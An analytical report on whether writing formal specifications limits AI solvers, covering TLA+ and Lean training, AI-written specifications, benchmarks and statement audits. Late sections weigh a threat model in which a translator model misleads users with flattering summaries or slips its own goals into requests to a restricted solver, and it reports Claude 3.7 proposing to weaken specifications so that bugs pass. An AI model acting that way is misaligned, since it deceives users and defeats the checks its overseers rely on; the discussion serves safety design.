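These figures come from different AI models with different budgets, so small differences between rows mean little. The last column also assumes that every statement can be proved or disproved, which may not be true of a few.

The shortage of people who can write statements is generally the tighter limit only when the solver can handle most of the problems. For competition problems, almost the only way to get more answers is to write more statements. For open research problems, a better solver could produce 30 times as many answers from existing statements. Without a better solver, the same increase would take 30 times as many statements of similar difficulty and a budget to attempt them all.

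As solvers improve, the limit shifts from solving problems toward stating them. For the OEIS conjectures, a perfect solver would have produced 11 times as many answers as AlphaProof Nexus, but only 3.3 times as many as Claude Opus 4.8 and about 2.3 times as many as Claude Fable 5 with its larger budget. Nobody had to rewrite the statements to get these gains. Prices have fallen too. In Moalla and colleagues' program, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a limit of $25 per problem to solve 66 of the hundred mixed statements, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did it with less than $9.

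Progress may not be steady. Adamczewski found that the newest models led the previous generation by only a few percentage points on the OEIS sample. Hard theorems can still take days to prove, and one successful attempt in Moalla and colleagues' experiments took 95 active hours. Still, with each improvement, some problems that were limited by the solver become limited by the supply of people who can state them, and this rarely reverses.

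### How far mathematics resembles engineering

Open mathematics is a favourable case for stating problems quickly. The OEIS conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so the Lean versions need few special definitions. Lean Eval accepts problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of setup. These collections therefore leave out most problems that are hard to state, so they can't show how often the difficulty of stating a problem holds people up.

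*Formal Conjectures* has the same bias. Its maintainers acknowledge that Mathlib's coverage restricts what they can include and that they favour famous conjectures and Erdős problems. Most of the collection is number theory and combinatorics, and only 122 of its 7,559 statements are labelled as information, communication and circuits. The choice of problems matters even within mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest mathematical successes have come from Erdős's problems, and mathematicians are studying what makes these unusual to learn how AI might affect other areas.

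Engineering specifications usually take days rather than minutes to write, so the solver has more time for each one. The proofs, like Claude's for the fuzz tests, are often long but need few new ideas.

The supply of people who can write specifications is therefore likely to become the limit in engineering before it does in open mathematics. This is a judgement, because researchers have not tested successive solvers on a large, varied set of engineering specifications. The CLEVER exercises are small programs, and TLAPS-Bench starts from finished specifications of at most a few hundred lines. If solvers turned out to fail on most realistic engineering specifications, the rule would imply that solving is the tighter limit in engineering.

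Some engineering questions are already close to mathematical statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted a better guarantee of how quickly an algorithm finds a balance between two opposing goals, making one quantity as small as possible while making another as large as possible. They stated the guarantee in Lean and left the schedule of step sizes blank. AlphaProof Nexus found a new schedule and a proof that it works. A restricted system would handle a request for a design in the same way. The researchers could state the problem this way because the algorithm already had a precise mathematical description and they knew which guarantee they wanted.

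Before a solver could design a safer aircraft controller, engineers would have to describe the aircraft, the weather it may meet and the failures it must survive. They might discover gaps in that description only after seeing a design that exploited them. The solver could be idle for most of that time. Solving would become the tighter limit if the finished specification called for a design that nobody knew how to build.

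## How quickly more people can be trained

If writing specifications becomes the tighter limit, employers can train more people to do it. The estimate that 1,000 to 4,000 people can specify a new system comes from a period when few companies asked for formal specifications. The number may be small because few people had a reason to learn, in which case it could rise quickly once a restricted system made specifications valuable. But if the reason is that the skill is very hard to learn, the shortage will last.

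### Two to three weeks at Amazon

The best-known evidence that people can learn quickly is now more than a decade old. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports that Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Engineers from beginners to the most senior had learned it from scratch and got "useful results in two to three weeks". Some did so in their evenings and weekends, without help or training.

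One of these engineers, Bogdan Munteanu, spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying an algorithm known to contain a subtle bug. Several design and code reviews had missed the bug, which surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker found it in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had already reviewed didn't work. Another engineer, Fan Zhang, specified a network algorithm in a couple of weeks, then taught colleagues in other teams while still fairly new to the language.

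Three weeks is about 120 working hours, so training 1,000 more engineers to this level would take roughly 67 person-years, little more than three times the effort that went into verifying seL4.

However, getting a useful result at Amazon was easier than writing a correct request to a restricted system would be. An engineer looking for bugs benefits from a model that leaves out half the properties she cares about, as long as the other half exposes a mistake. A solver given the same model as a request could violate every property she left out. Newcombe and colleagues themselves warn that making sure a model captures what matters is "a special skill" that takes thoughtful practice.

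They were also describing Amazon's early adopters, several of whom had taken up TLA+ on their own initiative. Marc Brooker, who co-wrote the 2015 article, later wrote *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* with Desai. They report that as Amazon spread formal methods beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it. They think the main reason was that TLA+ looks more like mathematics than like the programming languages most developers know.

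Amazon responded partly by changing the language. Since 2019 it has developed P, in which engineers describe a design as a set of state machines that send each other messages. Amazon's developers already think about their services in much this way, and teams working on its main storage and database products now use P. The developers of a restricted system could also accept a language that more engineers find natural, provided its rules were exact.

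### Why so few people learned

In *TLA+'s sudden rise to stardom*, the MongoDB researcher Murat Demirbas (2026) writes that engineers learned TLA+ only when a design problem had become more painful than learning the language would be. He had often seen a frustrated engineer take up TLA+, solve the problem within a week, and then not touch the language again for a year or two. Most engineers did serious design work too rarely to need it more often.

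Employers did little to change this. A manager at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, wrote in a statement published by Lamport that knowledge of TLA+ carried "significant weight" in hiring but was not a requirement. Amazon's managers were setting aside engineering time for TLA+ by 2015, which is stronger evidence of demand, but Amazon was one company and its systems were unusually difficult. Universities also did little. Brooker and Desai complain that degrees rarely include even basic formal reasoning, so graduates of top institutions find the tools hard to adopt.

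All this suggests that there have been few experts largely because few people needed the skill. Low demand may also explain why good judgement took so long to develop, since someone who writes one specification every two years gets little practice. A restricted system that needs a steady supply of specifications could give an engineer more practice in six months than she would once have had in ten years.

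Interest has grown in 2026. TLA+ rose from 208th to 89th place in a ranking of languages on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Demirbas. In September, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, mentioned that an AI model had used TLA+ to find timing bugs. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, welcomes the excitement that followed but points out that somebody must supply a property before anyone can verify it. The GitHub ranking is a poor measure of people's skill, because AI models may have written much of the new TLA+.

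### MongoDB's two workshops

MongoDB has run two workshops for its own engineers, in 2024 and May 2026, and Demirbas describes both in *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop*. The 2024 workshop lasted two days. After a day and a half of instruction on TLA+ and its syntax, the teachers tried to help people start their own models, but only "a person or two" managed it.

In 2026, the teachers cut the instruction to under two hours. They taught people enough to read and understand a model, and left the syntax to Claude Code. Participants then chose something from their current work to model, with the teachers available to help. Almost everyone got started, and almost all of those who did modelled part of a real project. Their subjects included a rewrite of a core subsystem, a data pipeline and a component of a distributed storage system.

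Several participants said modelling had revealed ambiguities in their designs, or ways a system might stop making progress, that they had not put into words before. One had tried to write TLA+ before AI models could help and found it "prohibitively difficult". When the teachers asked how likely people were to use TLA+ again, most answered 4 or 5 out of 5, and some answered 3. The most common suggestions for improvement were about making TLA+ a habit for engineers who don't normally use it.

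Comparing two workshops gives only very weak evidence. Demirbas estimates that the share of people who started modelling was about ten times higher in 2026, but gives no attendance figures and says elsewhere that few people came. The teaching had changed as well as the AI, since the 2026 teachers lectured much less, gave more individual help and had two more years of experience. Their students may also have been more motivated, because by then AI was writing more of their code and they had more reason to check it. Demirbas helped to teach the course and is a committed advocate of TLA+. The survey measured what participants thought of their models, not whether the models were right.

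Huang (2025) reports in *The AI Revolution in TLA+ Modeling* that a colleague on Microsoft's Azure Storage team used two AI assistants to write her first specification for a production system in five hours. She had previously only watched Lamport's training videos. Huang's own first specification took a month. Huang chose this single case to make a point, but like the MongoDB workshops, it suggests that AI can shorten the time to a first specification from weeks to hours.

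### Knowing what to leave out

Demirbas (2026) writes in *Thinking in TLA+* that AI is removing the difficulty of syntax and tools in formal specification, but that modelling judgement remains difficult. This is his term for knowing what to model, what to omit, and when to trust what the model shows.

Demirbas's example is Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database that keeps copies of data around the world. It offers customers five levels of consistency, which are promises about how closely the data they read will reflect recent changes. Demirbas modelled only what a customer can observe, as a log of operations, because modelling the whole database engine would create far too many states for a model checker to search. Each of the five promises then became a clear condition on that log. An AI assistant could help write the TLA+ for either model, but the engineer's job is to recognize that the smaller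 one is enough to answer the question.

Choosing properties also takes judgement. Beginners often write ones that are trivially true, much like the bank's overdraft guarantee. Demirbas warns that if the checker approves a model instantly, the model is probably too small or the properties too weak. For the same reason, the instructions for AI assistants from the 2026 workshop say that the assistant should ask the engineer which property she cares about before writing anything, and then aim for a model of only 50 to 200 lines.

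People usually pick up this judgement over years of working with others who have it, though Demirbas believes teachers can make it explicit and students can practise it. An expert can also speed up the learning. In one of his cases, from 2023, an Amazon engineer kept finding new exceptions in his six-page design for part of a database. Demirbas wrote a first TLA+ model, and over the following weekend the engineer, who had never used the language, wrote several variations of it.

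The expert chose what to leave out, so the newcomer could explore the design without making that choice. If experts spent 16 hours starting each 80-hour specification and newcomers did the rest, the same number of experts could support five times as many specifications. The 16 hours are only an illustration, but this arrangement would raise output much sooner than waiting for every newcomer to become an expert.

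Classroom experiments tend not to test judgement. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a study of seven master's students with six weeks of practice in Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside their code. The students succeeded in about 86% of the tasks they attempted with an AI tool. The tasks were standard exercises, such as sorting or reversing a list, and came with tests that would pass only if the specification was correct. The students could therefore check whether they had specified what was intended, which an engineer with a new design usually cannot do.

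### Courses and tools for ordinary engineers

The first university course to use Lean began at Carnegie Mellon in January 2015, and by May 2025 there had been more than 50, according to Lean FRO. If each had 30 students, about 1,500 people took one in those ten years. That is a useful addition to a small field, but many of those students will have learned to prove theorems that a teacher had already stated.

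DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to reach engineers who will never take such a course. Its 42-month *PROVERS* programme aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary software developers without greatly disrupting their work. According to the *PROVERS FAQ* (2023), the intended users are likely to have a bachelor's or master's degree but no training in formal methods.

The developers of Galois' *VERSE*, one project in the programme, are building CN, a language for writing specifications inside C programs. An engineer might begin by stating which parts of memory a function may use and later add what the function should do. She can test each statement with little effort before anyone attempts a proof, so even a partial specification is useful to her. Banerjee and Pierce (2024), in *VERSE*, promised a rigorous evaluation on a real system, but Galois' description of the project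 sets out its aims and gives no measurements of how quickly engineers learn CN.

Another team in the programme, Li, Lam and colleagues (2026), reports a less encouraging result in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*. The team worked with engineers at the defence company BAE Systems who were proficient programmers but had no training in formal methods. The engineers thought learning a new annotation language would take too much time, and preferred tools that needed no manual work. They also thought in terms of test cases and found it strange to describe what a function must do for every possible input.

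The researchers tried CN, among other tools. With a similar tool, Frama-Clang, a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9 needed seven lines of annotation to prove only that the sum, 45, was greater than zero. Most of those lines were there to help the tool find the proof, and a solver could write them. But the engineers had no written requirements for individual functions, so someone would still have had to decide what each function should do. Li and colleagues report the views of a single team and did not run a formal user study.

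In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (2026), Tahat, Hardin and colleagues at Collins Aerospace list the skill needed to write properties among the barriers to adoption. They are trying to have AI translate engineers' written requirements so that engineers don't have to use the formal language at all.

*Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by a US defence official, gives the limited supply of expertise in government and industry as one reason formal methods have spread slowly. DARPA is running further pilot projects until 2028, so better evidence on what ordinary engineers can do may be two years away.

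### How long a tenfold increase would take

Mathlib's contributors provide the only growth rate based on people who have published formal work. There were about 425 in January 2024 and 770 in August 2026, which is 31 months later. If the number keeps growing by the same percentage each year, the time to a tenfold increase is:

```
years = (31 / 12) × ln(10) / ln(770 / 425) ≈ 10
```

Mathlib would have 7,700 contributors in the summer of 2036. If the number of people who can specify a new system grew at the same rate, the central estimate would rise from 2,000 to 20,000, and the posing rate would also rise tenfold.

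The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| The 770 include authors of the older library, so growth starts from 425 | 10 years |
| The 770 cover only the current library, so growth starts from 210 | 4.6 years |
| Expertise grows as fast as membership of the Lean forum did from 2021 to 2024 | 9.4 years |
| Mathlib gains the same number of contributors each year, about 134 | 52 years |

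The 4.6-year figure is probably too optimistic. Some people who had already written for the older library first contributed to the current one after the count of 210, which raised the total without adding anyone to the field. The 52-year figure is probably too pessimistic, given how much interest has grown in 2026.

Contributor growth may also overstate growth in skill. The total doesn't fall when people leave, and it may be rising partly because AI models now write Lean for newcomers who couldn't write it themselves. The total also misses use of Lean inside companies, and growth there would bias the count downward.

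The number of people trusted to approve changes to Mathlib has grown much less, if at all. Baanen and colleagues put it at around 30 in 2025, and a year later it was 28. Many contributors are volunteers, and most maintainers also have teaching, supervision or administrative duties. Maintainers' reviews are one of the main ways newcomers learn good design, so a rush of beginners would take up more of the maintainers' time just when there was more to check. If there were ten times as many writers but no more auditors, each auditor would have ten times as many statements to review.

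## Specifications written by AI

Training enough specialists could take a decade, but users of a restricted system may not need the training. They could describe a problem in ordinary English and have an AI model write the formal specification. If that works, anyone who can explain what she wants can pose a problem, and the second premise of the cap argument fails. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that people no longer need to write Lean or Python code because AI can generate it. But Lean code includes both statements and proofs, and AI's record is more mixed with statements than with proofs.

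### From a sentence to a specification

Researchers call this translation autoformalisation. It usually takes several steps. Suppose a user asks for a routine that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. The model starts with a draft:

```
def Spec (input output : List ℤ) : Prop :=
  output.Nodup ∧ ∀ x, x ∈ output ↔ x ∈ input
```

The draft requires that no number appear twice in the output, and that a number be in the output exactly when it is in the input.

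Lean then type-checks the draft, confirming that every name exists and every part fits together. If the model had written `output.NoDuplicates`, Lean would have reported an error because that name doesn't exist. The model uses the error message to repair the draft and tries again, as many times as needed, without involving the user.

The next step is to check the draft against examples. Given [3, 5, 3, 8], the user expects [3, 5, 8]. The draft allows that answer and rules out [3, 3, 5, 8], but it also allows [8, 5, 3]. If the order matters to her, the model can add `output.Sublist input`, which requires that the output can be made by deleting entries from the input. The same example would expose a misunderstanding if another user had wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, because that user would expect [5, 8].

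Finally, the model translates the specification back into English: "The output contains each number from the input once, in the order in which they appear there." That sounds right, and the user would probably approve it. But neither the English sentence nor the specification determines which 3 to delete, so the specification still allows both [3, 5, 8] and [5, 3, 8].

The proof checker gives much less protection against a model's bad specifications than against its bad proofs, because it rejects only specifications that are badly formed. The examples and the back-translation have to catch specifications that are well formed but wrong.

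### How well models write TLA+

In June 2025, the TLA+ consultant Hillel Wayne tried Claude 3.7 and described the results in his newsletter, Computer Things. Claude fixed syntax errors that confuse beginners and accurately explained error reports with more than 20 steps. When Wayne described a property precisely in English, Claude could write it in TLA+.

Claude did badly when he asked it to think of properties itself. Almost everything it suggested was trivial, uninteresting or too closely tied to details of the implementation. Its repairs could also be dangerous. When the model checker found a bug caused by two processes acting at the same time, Claude often proposed changing the specification to allow such clashes or to assume they never happen. A solver given that specification would return a design with the same bug and a valid proof. This was one expert's informal trial, and Claude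 3.7 is now several generations old.

A much larger test, *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, covers 30 models and a set of 205 specifications. At best, 26.6% of the outputs were valid TLA+ and 8.6% passed the model checker. These figures are weak evidence about the best current models. Twenty-five of the 30 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the two that the researchers highlight are versions of DeepSeek R1, from early 2025. Every success came from "progressive" prompting, which the researchers contrast with asking directly or showing a few examples. They tried the five proprietary models only with a few examples, and none of those attempts passed. The researchers also evidently didn't test every model on all 205 specifications, since the number of runs works out at 26 for each model and prompting style.

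*TLA+-Bench* (2026) contains 403 specifications that a model checker has confirmed. The strongest model tested wrote a correct specification 16% of the time, or 26% when it was told which names the test files used. The higher figure is fairer here because a user of a restricted system wouldn't care what the model called a variable. The researchers also graded the same outputs under several rules that earlier benchmarks had left unstated. The share marked correct ranged from 1.7% to 10.0%, so scores from different TLA+ benchmarks are hard to compare.

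Both tests start from English descriptions. SysMoBench, the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, instead asks for TLA+ models of eleven real systems, from a simple lock to databases spread over many servers. It checks whether a model is valid TLA+, whether the model checker can run it, whether it matches recorded behaviour of the real program, and whether it has the properties it should. In the first tests, which used AI models from mid-2025, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced valid TLA+ for the database etcd when given the code and a list of what to model. Less than 8% of the actions it described matched the program.

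The developers have since rerun the benchmark with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. In an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers, they report that the models scored nearly perfectly on writing valid TLA+ but averaged about 46% on matching the program and 41% on properties. Gemini 3.1 scored 81% on properties, and the weakest model scored 16%.

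Many of the errors came from repeating textbook material. When the developers asked Claude for a specification of etcd, it produced a polished one that closely followed the appendix of a well-known research paper and had little to do with etcd's own code. Claude Sonnet made another error in specifying ZooKeeper, whose servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. A server's new vote replaces its old one in ZooKeeper, but the specification kept both, so it allowed vote counts that never occur in the real program.

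The same team has built Specula, an agent in which a model reads the code, decides what to describe, runs the tools and revises its work. It gets full marks on SysMoBench for both matching the program and satisfying the properties. This is a large improvement, but the team designed both the agent and the test, and people still write the template of properties for each system. An agent that models existing code can also settle any doubt by reading or running that code, which is impossible when a user asks for something new.

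Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at choosing what to check. Claude Opus 5.5 exposed the timing bugs that Boris Cherny mentioned in September by formalising some of Anthropic's software. According to Tolmach and Klaus, a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. The model must have found some properties worth checking, which Claude 3.7 could rarely do. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run can't establish that the code is correct. Somebody would also have to know that the list of properties is complete.

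### Small programs in Lean

AI has improved fastest at specifying small programs. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o4-mini did best on Verina, a Lean benchmark, writing sound and complete specifications for 51% of the tasks, according to the newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, using CLEVER, the 161 programming exercises that Thakur and colleagues had specified by hand.

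Every draft from all three agents compiled. To test whether a draft was right, the agent then tried to prove it equivalent to the handwritten specification. In its first run, Claude proved equivalence for 59 of the 161 problems, compared with 3 for the best system in the original 2025 evaluation, which had much less time per problem. Difficulty with the proofs themselves was rarely the reason Claude failed. In 66 cases, it argued that the handwritten specification was wrong.

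It was often right. Sosso and colleagues combined the findings from several runs and sent them to Thakur and colleagues, who agreed that 80 of their 161 specifications had errors, even though people had reviewed each one. The share of their statements that were right, r in the formula for the posing rate, was therefore about 0.5, the lowest value in the range assumed earlier.

Claude's first run produced provably equivalent specifications for 58 (72.5%) of the 80 exercises whose handwritten specifications were sound. That standard is strict, because a draft fails if its reading of the English is reasonable but different. If any defensible reading counts, 147 of Claude's 161 drafts were valid (91%), as were 84.5% of GPT-5.4's and 75% of Kimi's. These higher figures depend largely on the agents' own judgement, though the researchers checked Claude's work for obvious mistakes. Claude's true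 success rate is probably between 72.5% and 91%.

In a second run, the researchers gave the agents guidelines and worked examples. The number of drafts in which Claude found its own mistakes fell from 10 to 2, but the number that differed from the handwritten version because the English had two defensible readings rose from 22 to 31. The researchers then asked Claude for every reasonable reading of 105 exercises. It wrote 290 specifications, of which only 15 were equivalent to the handwritten ones. Better models won't remove this ambiguity, because the user's sentence doesn't specify which reading the user meant.

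The second premise now looks false for requests this small. A programmer with no training in Lean can get a specification from AI that is at least as likely to be right as one written by CLEVER's annotators, though she may have to answer a question or two about what she meant.

### Who wrote the statements in two large projects

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents completed the first full formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, published in September, reports that the agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and finished in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected it to take years. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of all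 the statements, each with a plain-language description.

In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem. According to the paper's timeline, they otherwise only offered encouragement and commented on priorities. AI agents wrote the other statements, checked each other's work and proved the statements. They could draw on a published account of the proof, on Mathlib and on 106 files adapted from two earlier projects. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. At 35 minutes each, the PutnamBench figure for competition problems, stating them would have taken one person nearly ten years, and many were far harder to state than competition problems.

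Such work does not require a laboratory's resources either. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem concerns writing large odd numbers as sums of three primes.

The agents were still making mistakes on the last day of the Fermat project. That morning, one reported that a lemma it had approved as a reviewer was false. Another agent had found the counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. That evening, about 90 minutes before the proof was complete, an agent discovered that it had approved a second false lemma.

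These errors could waste time but couldn't invalidate the result, because a false lemma can't be proved in Lean. The agents could also have defined an advanced concept wrongly and proved true theorems about the wrong thing. But the final statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a comparison tool confirmed that it matches Mathlib's version. Any valid proof of it therefore proves Fermat's Last Theorem, whatever the intermediate definitions.

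People wrote the final statement, which was the only one that no later proof tested. A request for an aircraft controller would be much less protected, because its definitions of the aircraft and the weather are part of the final statement. A mistake in one of those definitions could survive every proof.

Claude had a narrower role in Anthropic and Theorem's work on 123 software libraries. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic turned the fuzz tests into formal properties, and Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq. Claude also patched some bugs, but it mainly served as a solver. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of programs it could not prove correct so that other people's solvers can attempt the proofs.

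Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the model of the processor and operating system behind the proofs also needs validation, since a mistake in the model could undermine the proofs. The project is therefore strong evidence that AI can prove a great many statements about real software, but much weaker evidence that it can decide what to prove.

A project at the cryptography company Succinct comes closer to what users of a restricted system would need. Its staff had Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 draft the Lean definitions and theorem statements that everyone would have to trust, a step that Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* calls the main bottleneck for the people involved. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the staff spent most of their time revising them until a person could follow every line.

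Even a correct AI-written definition can make the solver's work harder, as *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* explains. For example, a proof assistant may easily handle a sorting routine that works through a list from one end but have difficulty with an equivalent one that starts from the other end.

### AI that proposes its own problems

Even with a perfect translator, someone has to pose the problems. In mathematics, researchers are trying to automate that too, with systems that invent conjectures. If such a system wrote its conjectures in Lean, it could supply a solver with problems that no person had to pose.

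Programs have proposed conjectures since the 1970s, and producing them in bulk is no longer difficult. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) cites 2025 work that generated Lean conjectures on a large scale and screened out badly formed or trivial ones. Producing conjectures that matter is harder. The paper notes that existing systems aim to construct mathematical objects and do not directly select for what it calls "high taste" problems.

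Several systems from 2026 try to do better. HypothesiX, described in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), is designed to look for new conjectures without human intervention. The paper gives numerical evidence for some of the results, but this falls well short of proof. *MECA* (2026) describes a group of agents that develop each conjecture together with a mechanism, an idea that could explain why it is true. The agents drop any conjecture they settle along the way. Finding a valid mechanism may be useful progress even if nobody proves the conjecture.

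*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) adds an AI reviewer that searches the literature, runs calculations and recommends whether to pursue, revise or drop a conjecture. It also scores the conjecture from 1 to 3 for interest, ambition and the need for new methods, with the lowest interest score meaning that "few would care".

Giving that score requires predicting what mathematicians care about, so the reviewer needs a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. The developers of a restricted system would therefore have to keep the reviewer away from the solver. They could instead run the solver on unfiltered conjectures, but most of the answers would probably interest nobody.

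Machines that generate conjectures would also help most in open mathematics, which already has a backlog of formal statements. Statements are more likely to run short in engineering, where the useful questions depend on what people want from a railway or a bank, and a machine cannot work that out from existing theorems.

### Whether a translator defeats the restriction

Turning ordinary language into a specification takes some knowledge of people. A model translating "remove duplicates" has to infer what the writer probably meant, using what it learned from its training text about how people use words. The developers of a restricted system want to exclude this knowledge because they fear the system would use it to manipulate people or to produce designs that merely look good. Building the translator into the system would therefore defeat the purpose of the restriction.

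Supporters of the design can reply that the translator and the solver could be separate systems. The user would talk to an ordinary language model, which would write a Lean file, and the solver would receive that file without its comments or meaningful names. A solver never trained on human text would learn little more about people from this file than from one written by a specialist.

The translator could also be much weaker than the solver. The case for restricting an AI is strongest when it far exceeds human ability, and translation doesn't seem to require an AI like that. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, could already do most of the CLEVER exercises.

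This reply keeps the solver from learning about people, but leaves the user dependent on the translator, the less restricted of the two systems. In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, an engineer wants a design for a city's transit network. If she can't read Lean, she must rely on the translator's English account of her specification. If the translator's developers trained it partly on user satisfaction, it may have learned to write accounts that satisfy users. Its specification might omit any requirement for trains at night, while its summary describes "a reliable service throughout the city". The solver could then return a network whose last train leaves at nine, and the checker would confirm that the network meets the specification.

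Unlike the solver, the translator could aim for her approval. Specifications written this way therefore have the same problem that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid for designs.

A translator that had acquired harmful goals would be a more serious problem, since it would have access to a solver more capable than itself. It could add its own request to a user's, or word a request so that the answer served its own goals as well as the user's. Without a translator, only people who could write formal specifications could misuse the solver in this way. The developers could require the user to approve every file before it reached the solver, but her approval would provide little protection if she couldn't read the file.

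Still, the user depends on the translator less than she would if it also wrote the program or proof. A specification is usually far shorter than either, and a specialist can read it later if something seems wrong, though this advantage shrinks as the definitions grow. The translator mostly saves time for an engineer who reads Lean well, and isolating the solver still benefits her. A user who can't read Lean can trust a request only as much as she trusts the translator that wrote it.

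For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by using an ordinary program as the translator. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes rocq-dove, a tool for translating code from Rocq to Lean. Given any Rocq source code, it generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. Theorem Labs wants to build one such generator for each kind of task, so that nobody has to write a specification for each problem. Amazon's tool for customers' access rules works similarly. Neither relies on a guess about what a person meant, but each handles only the kinds of request its developers planned for.

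For everything else, developers could have several different models translate the same request, then have the solver check whether the translations are equivalent. This is a formal question, so the solver would need no knowledge of people. If two translations differed, the solver could look for an input they treat differently, such as [3, 5, 3, 8], and the user could choose the output she wanted without reading any Lean.

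This would catch many ambiguities, but not a mistake that all the translators shared, and models trained on similar text probably share quite a few. In the Fermat project, Claude agents caught many of each other's errors, yet some false lemmas passed at least one review. Examples also help less with large requests, because few people could look at two complete transit networks and tell which one followed from the specification they meant.

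## Checking that a specification says what was meant

Even if AI models write every specification, someone still has to check whether each one matches what its user meant. This check, called a statement audit, needs some of the same experts who can write specifications, so it also limits how many requests reach the solver.

### Why a program cannot do the whole check

A proof checker compares a formal proof with a formal statement. It can't check whether the statement matches the intention behind it, because the intention exists in someone's head or in an English sentence that describes it incompletely, so a program has nothing exact to compare the statement with. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) follows a problem from its English source to a published test score and points out that Lean's kernel provides certainty at only one step, the comparison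 of the proof with the formal statement.

If the user already had a trusted formal version of her request, a program could compare the new one with it, but somebody would have had to audit the trusted version. The program also couldn't just check whether each statement implies the other, because unrelated statements can pass that test, as Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemantEq*. For example, Lean's library contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational, so a prover can show that either fact "implies" the other by ignoring the premise and proving the conclusion directly. More unrelated pairs pass with a stronger prover because it can prove more statements this way.

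Having the solver compare several AI translations of one request is less useful when the translations are plain theorems. The comparison works for a routine that removes duplicates, because the solver must show that two translations allow the same outputs for every input. But if a solver can prove two plain theorems, it will find them equivalent even if they state different things.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting two statements as equivalent only if small permitted steps, such as reordering conditions or applying an equation from the library, turn each into the other. In a test of 100 mismatched pairs, their program accepted none, while an older method accepted 54. However, their program failed to recognise about a third of the matching pairs in another collection. It would also approve a statement that copied a mistake from the trusted version.

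*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) shows what can go wrong when AI writes all the Lean. At the author's request, GPT-5.6-Sol worked day and night for eight days to formalise the paper, and it found and repaired gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed. Checking the Lean version against the manuscript then revealed that, in two branches, the main theorem relied on extra hypotheses that the model had not derived from the paper's assumptions. Lean can accept a theorem with extra hypotheses as valid even when it differs from the theorem in the paper.

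### A Lean audit, step by step

Rothgang gives a short checklist for reviewing someone else's formalisation. The reviewer reads the main statement, examines the definitions with particular care and lists the axioms. They also check for hypotheses that nothing can satisfy, a mistake that is easy to miss.

Suppose a user wants a proof that if p is the smallest period of a repeating sequence, every other period is a multiple of p. An AI model writes this:

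```
def Periodic (w : ℕ → ℕ) (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i, w (i + p) = w i

theorem smallest_period_divides (w : ℕ → ℕ) (p : ℕ)
    (hpos : 0 < p) (hper : Periodic w p)
    (hmin : ∀ q < p, ¬ Periodic w q) :
    ∀ q, Periodic w q → p ∣ q
```

The auditor reads the main statement and puts each part into English, ignoring the theorem's name. The conditions are that the sequence w has a number at every position, p is positive, w repeats after p steps, and no smaller q is a period. The conclusion is that p divides every period. So far this matches the request. She also looks for missing conditions and misspelt names. Lean can treat an undeclared name as a new variable, so a typo may change the meaning of a statement that still compiles. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning that feature off.

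The auditor reads each definition. `Periodic w p` means that every entry of `w` equals the entry p places later. She tries small values and notices that when p is 0, the condition becomes `w i = w i`, so every sequence has period 0. In a larger project, she would also check the definitions this one depends on, continuing until she reached ones she trusted.

She can usually stop checking when she reaches Mathlib's definitions, because experts have audited them, but she still has to know what they mean. Mathlib treats a vector space as a case of a more general object, called a module, and has no separate definition for it. Its definition of a manifold, a kind of curved space, is more general than any textbook's, according to Rothgang. A mathematician who knows the subject but not the library may not recognise familiar concepts.

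How much checking a formal statement needs depends on the field. Adamczewski considers misformalisation relatively unlikely in conjectures about integer sequences, because they mostly use whole numbers and elementary operations. A statement in algebraic geometry can rest on a long chain of definitions, which leaves more to check.

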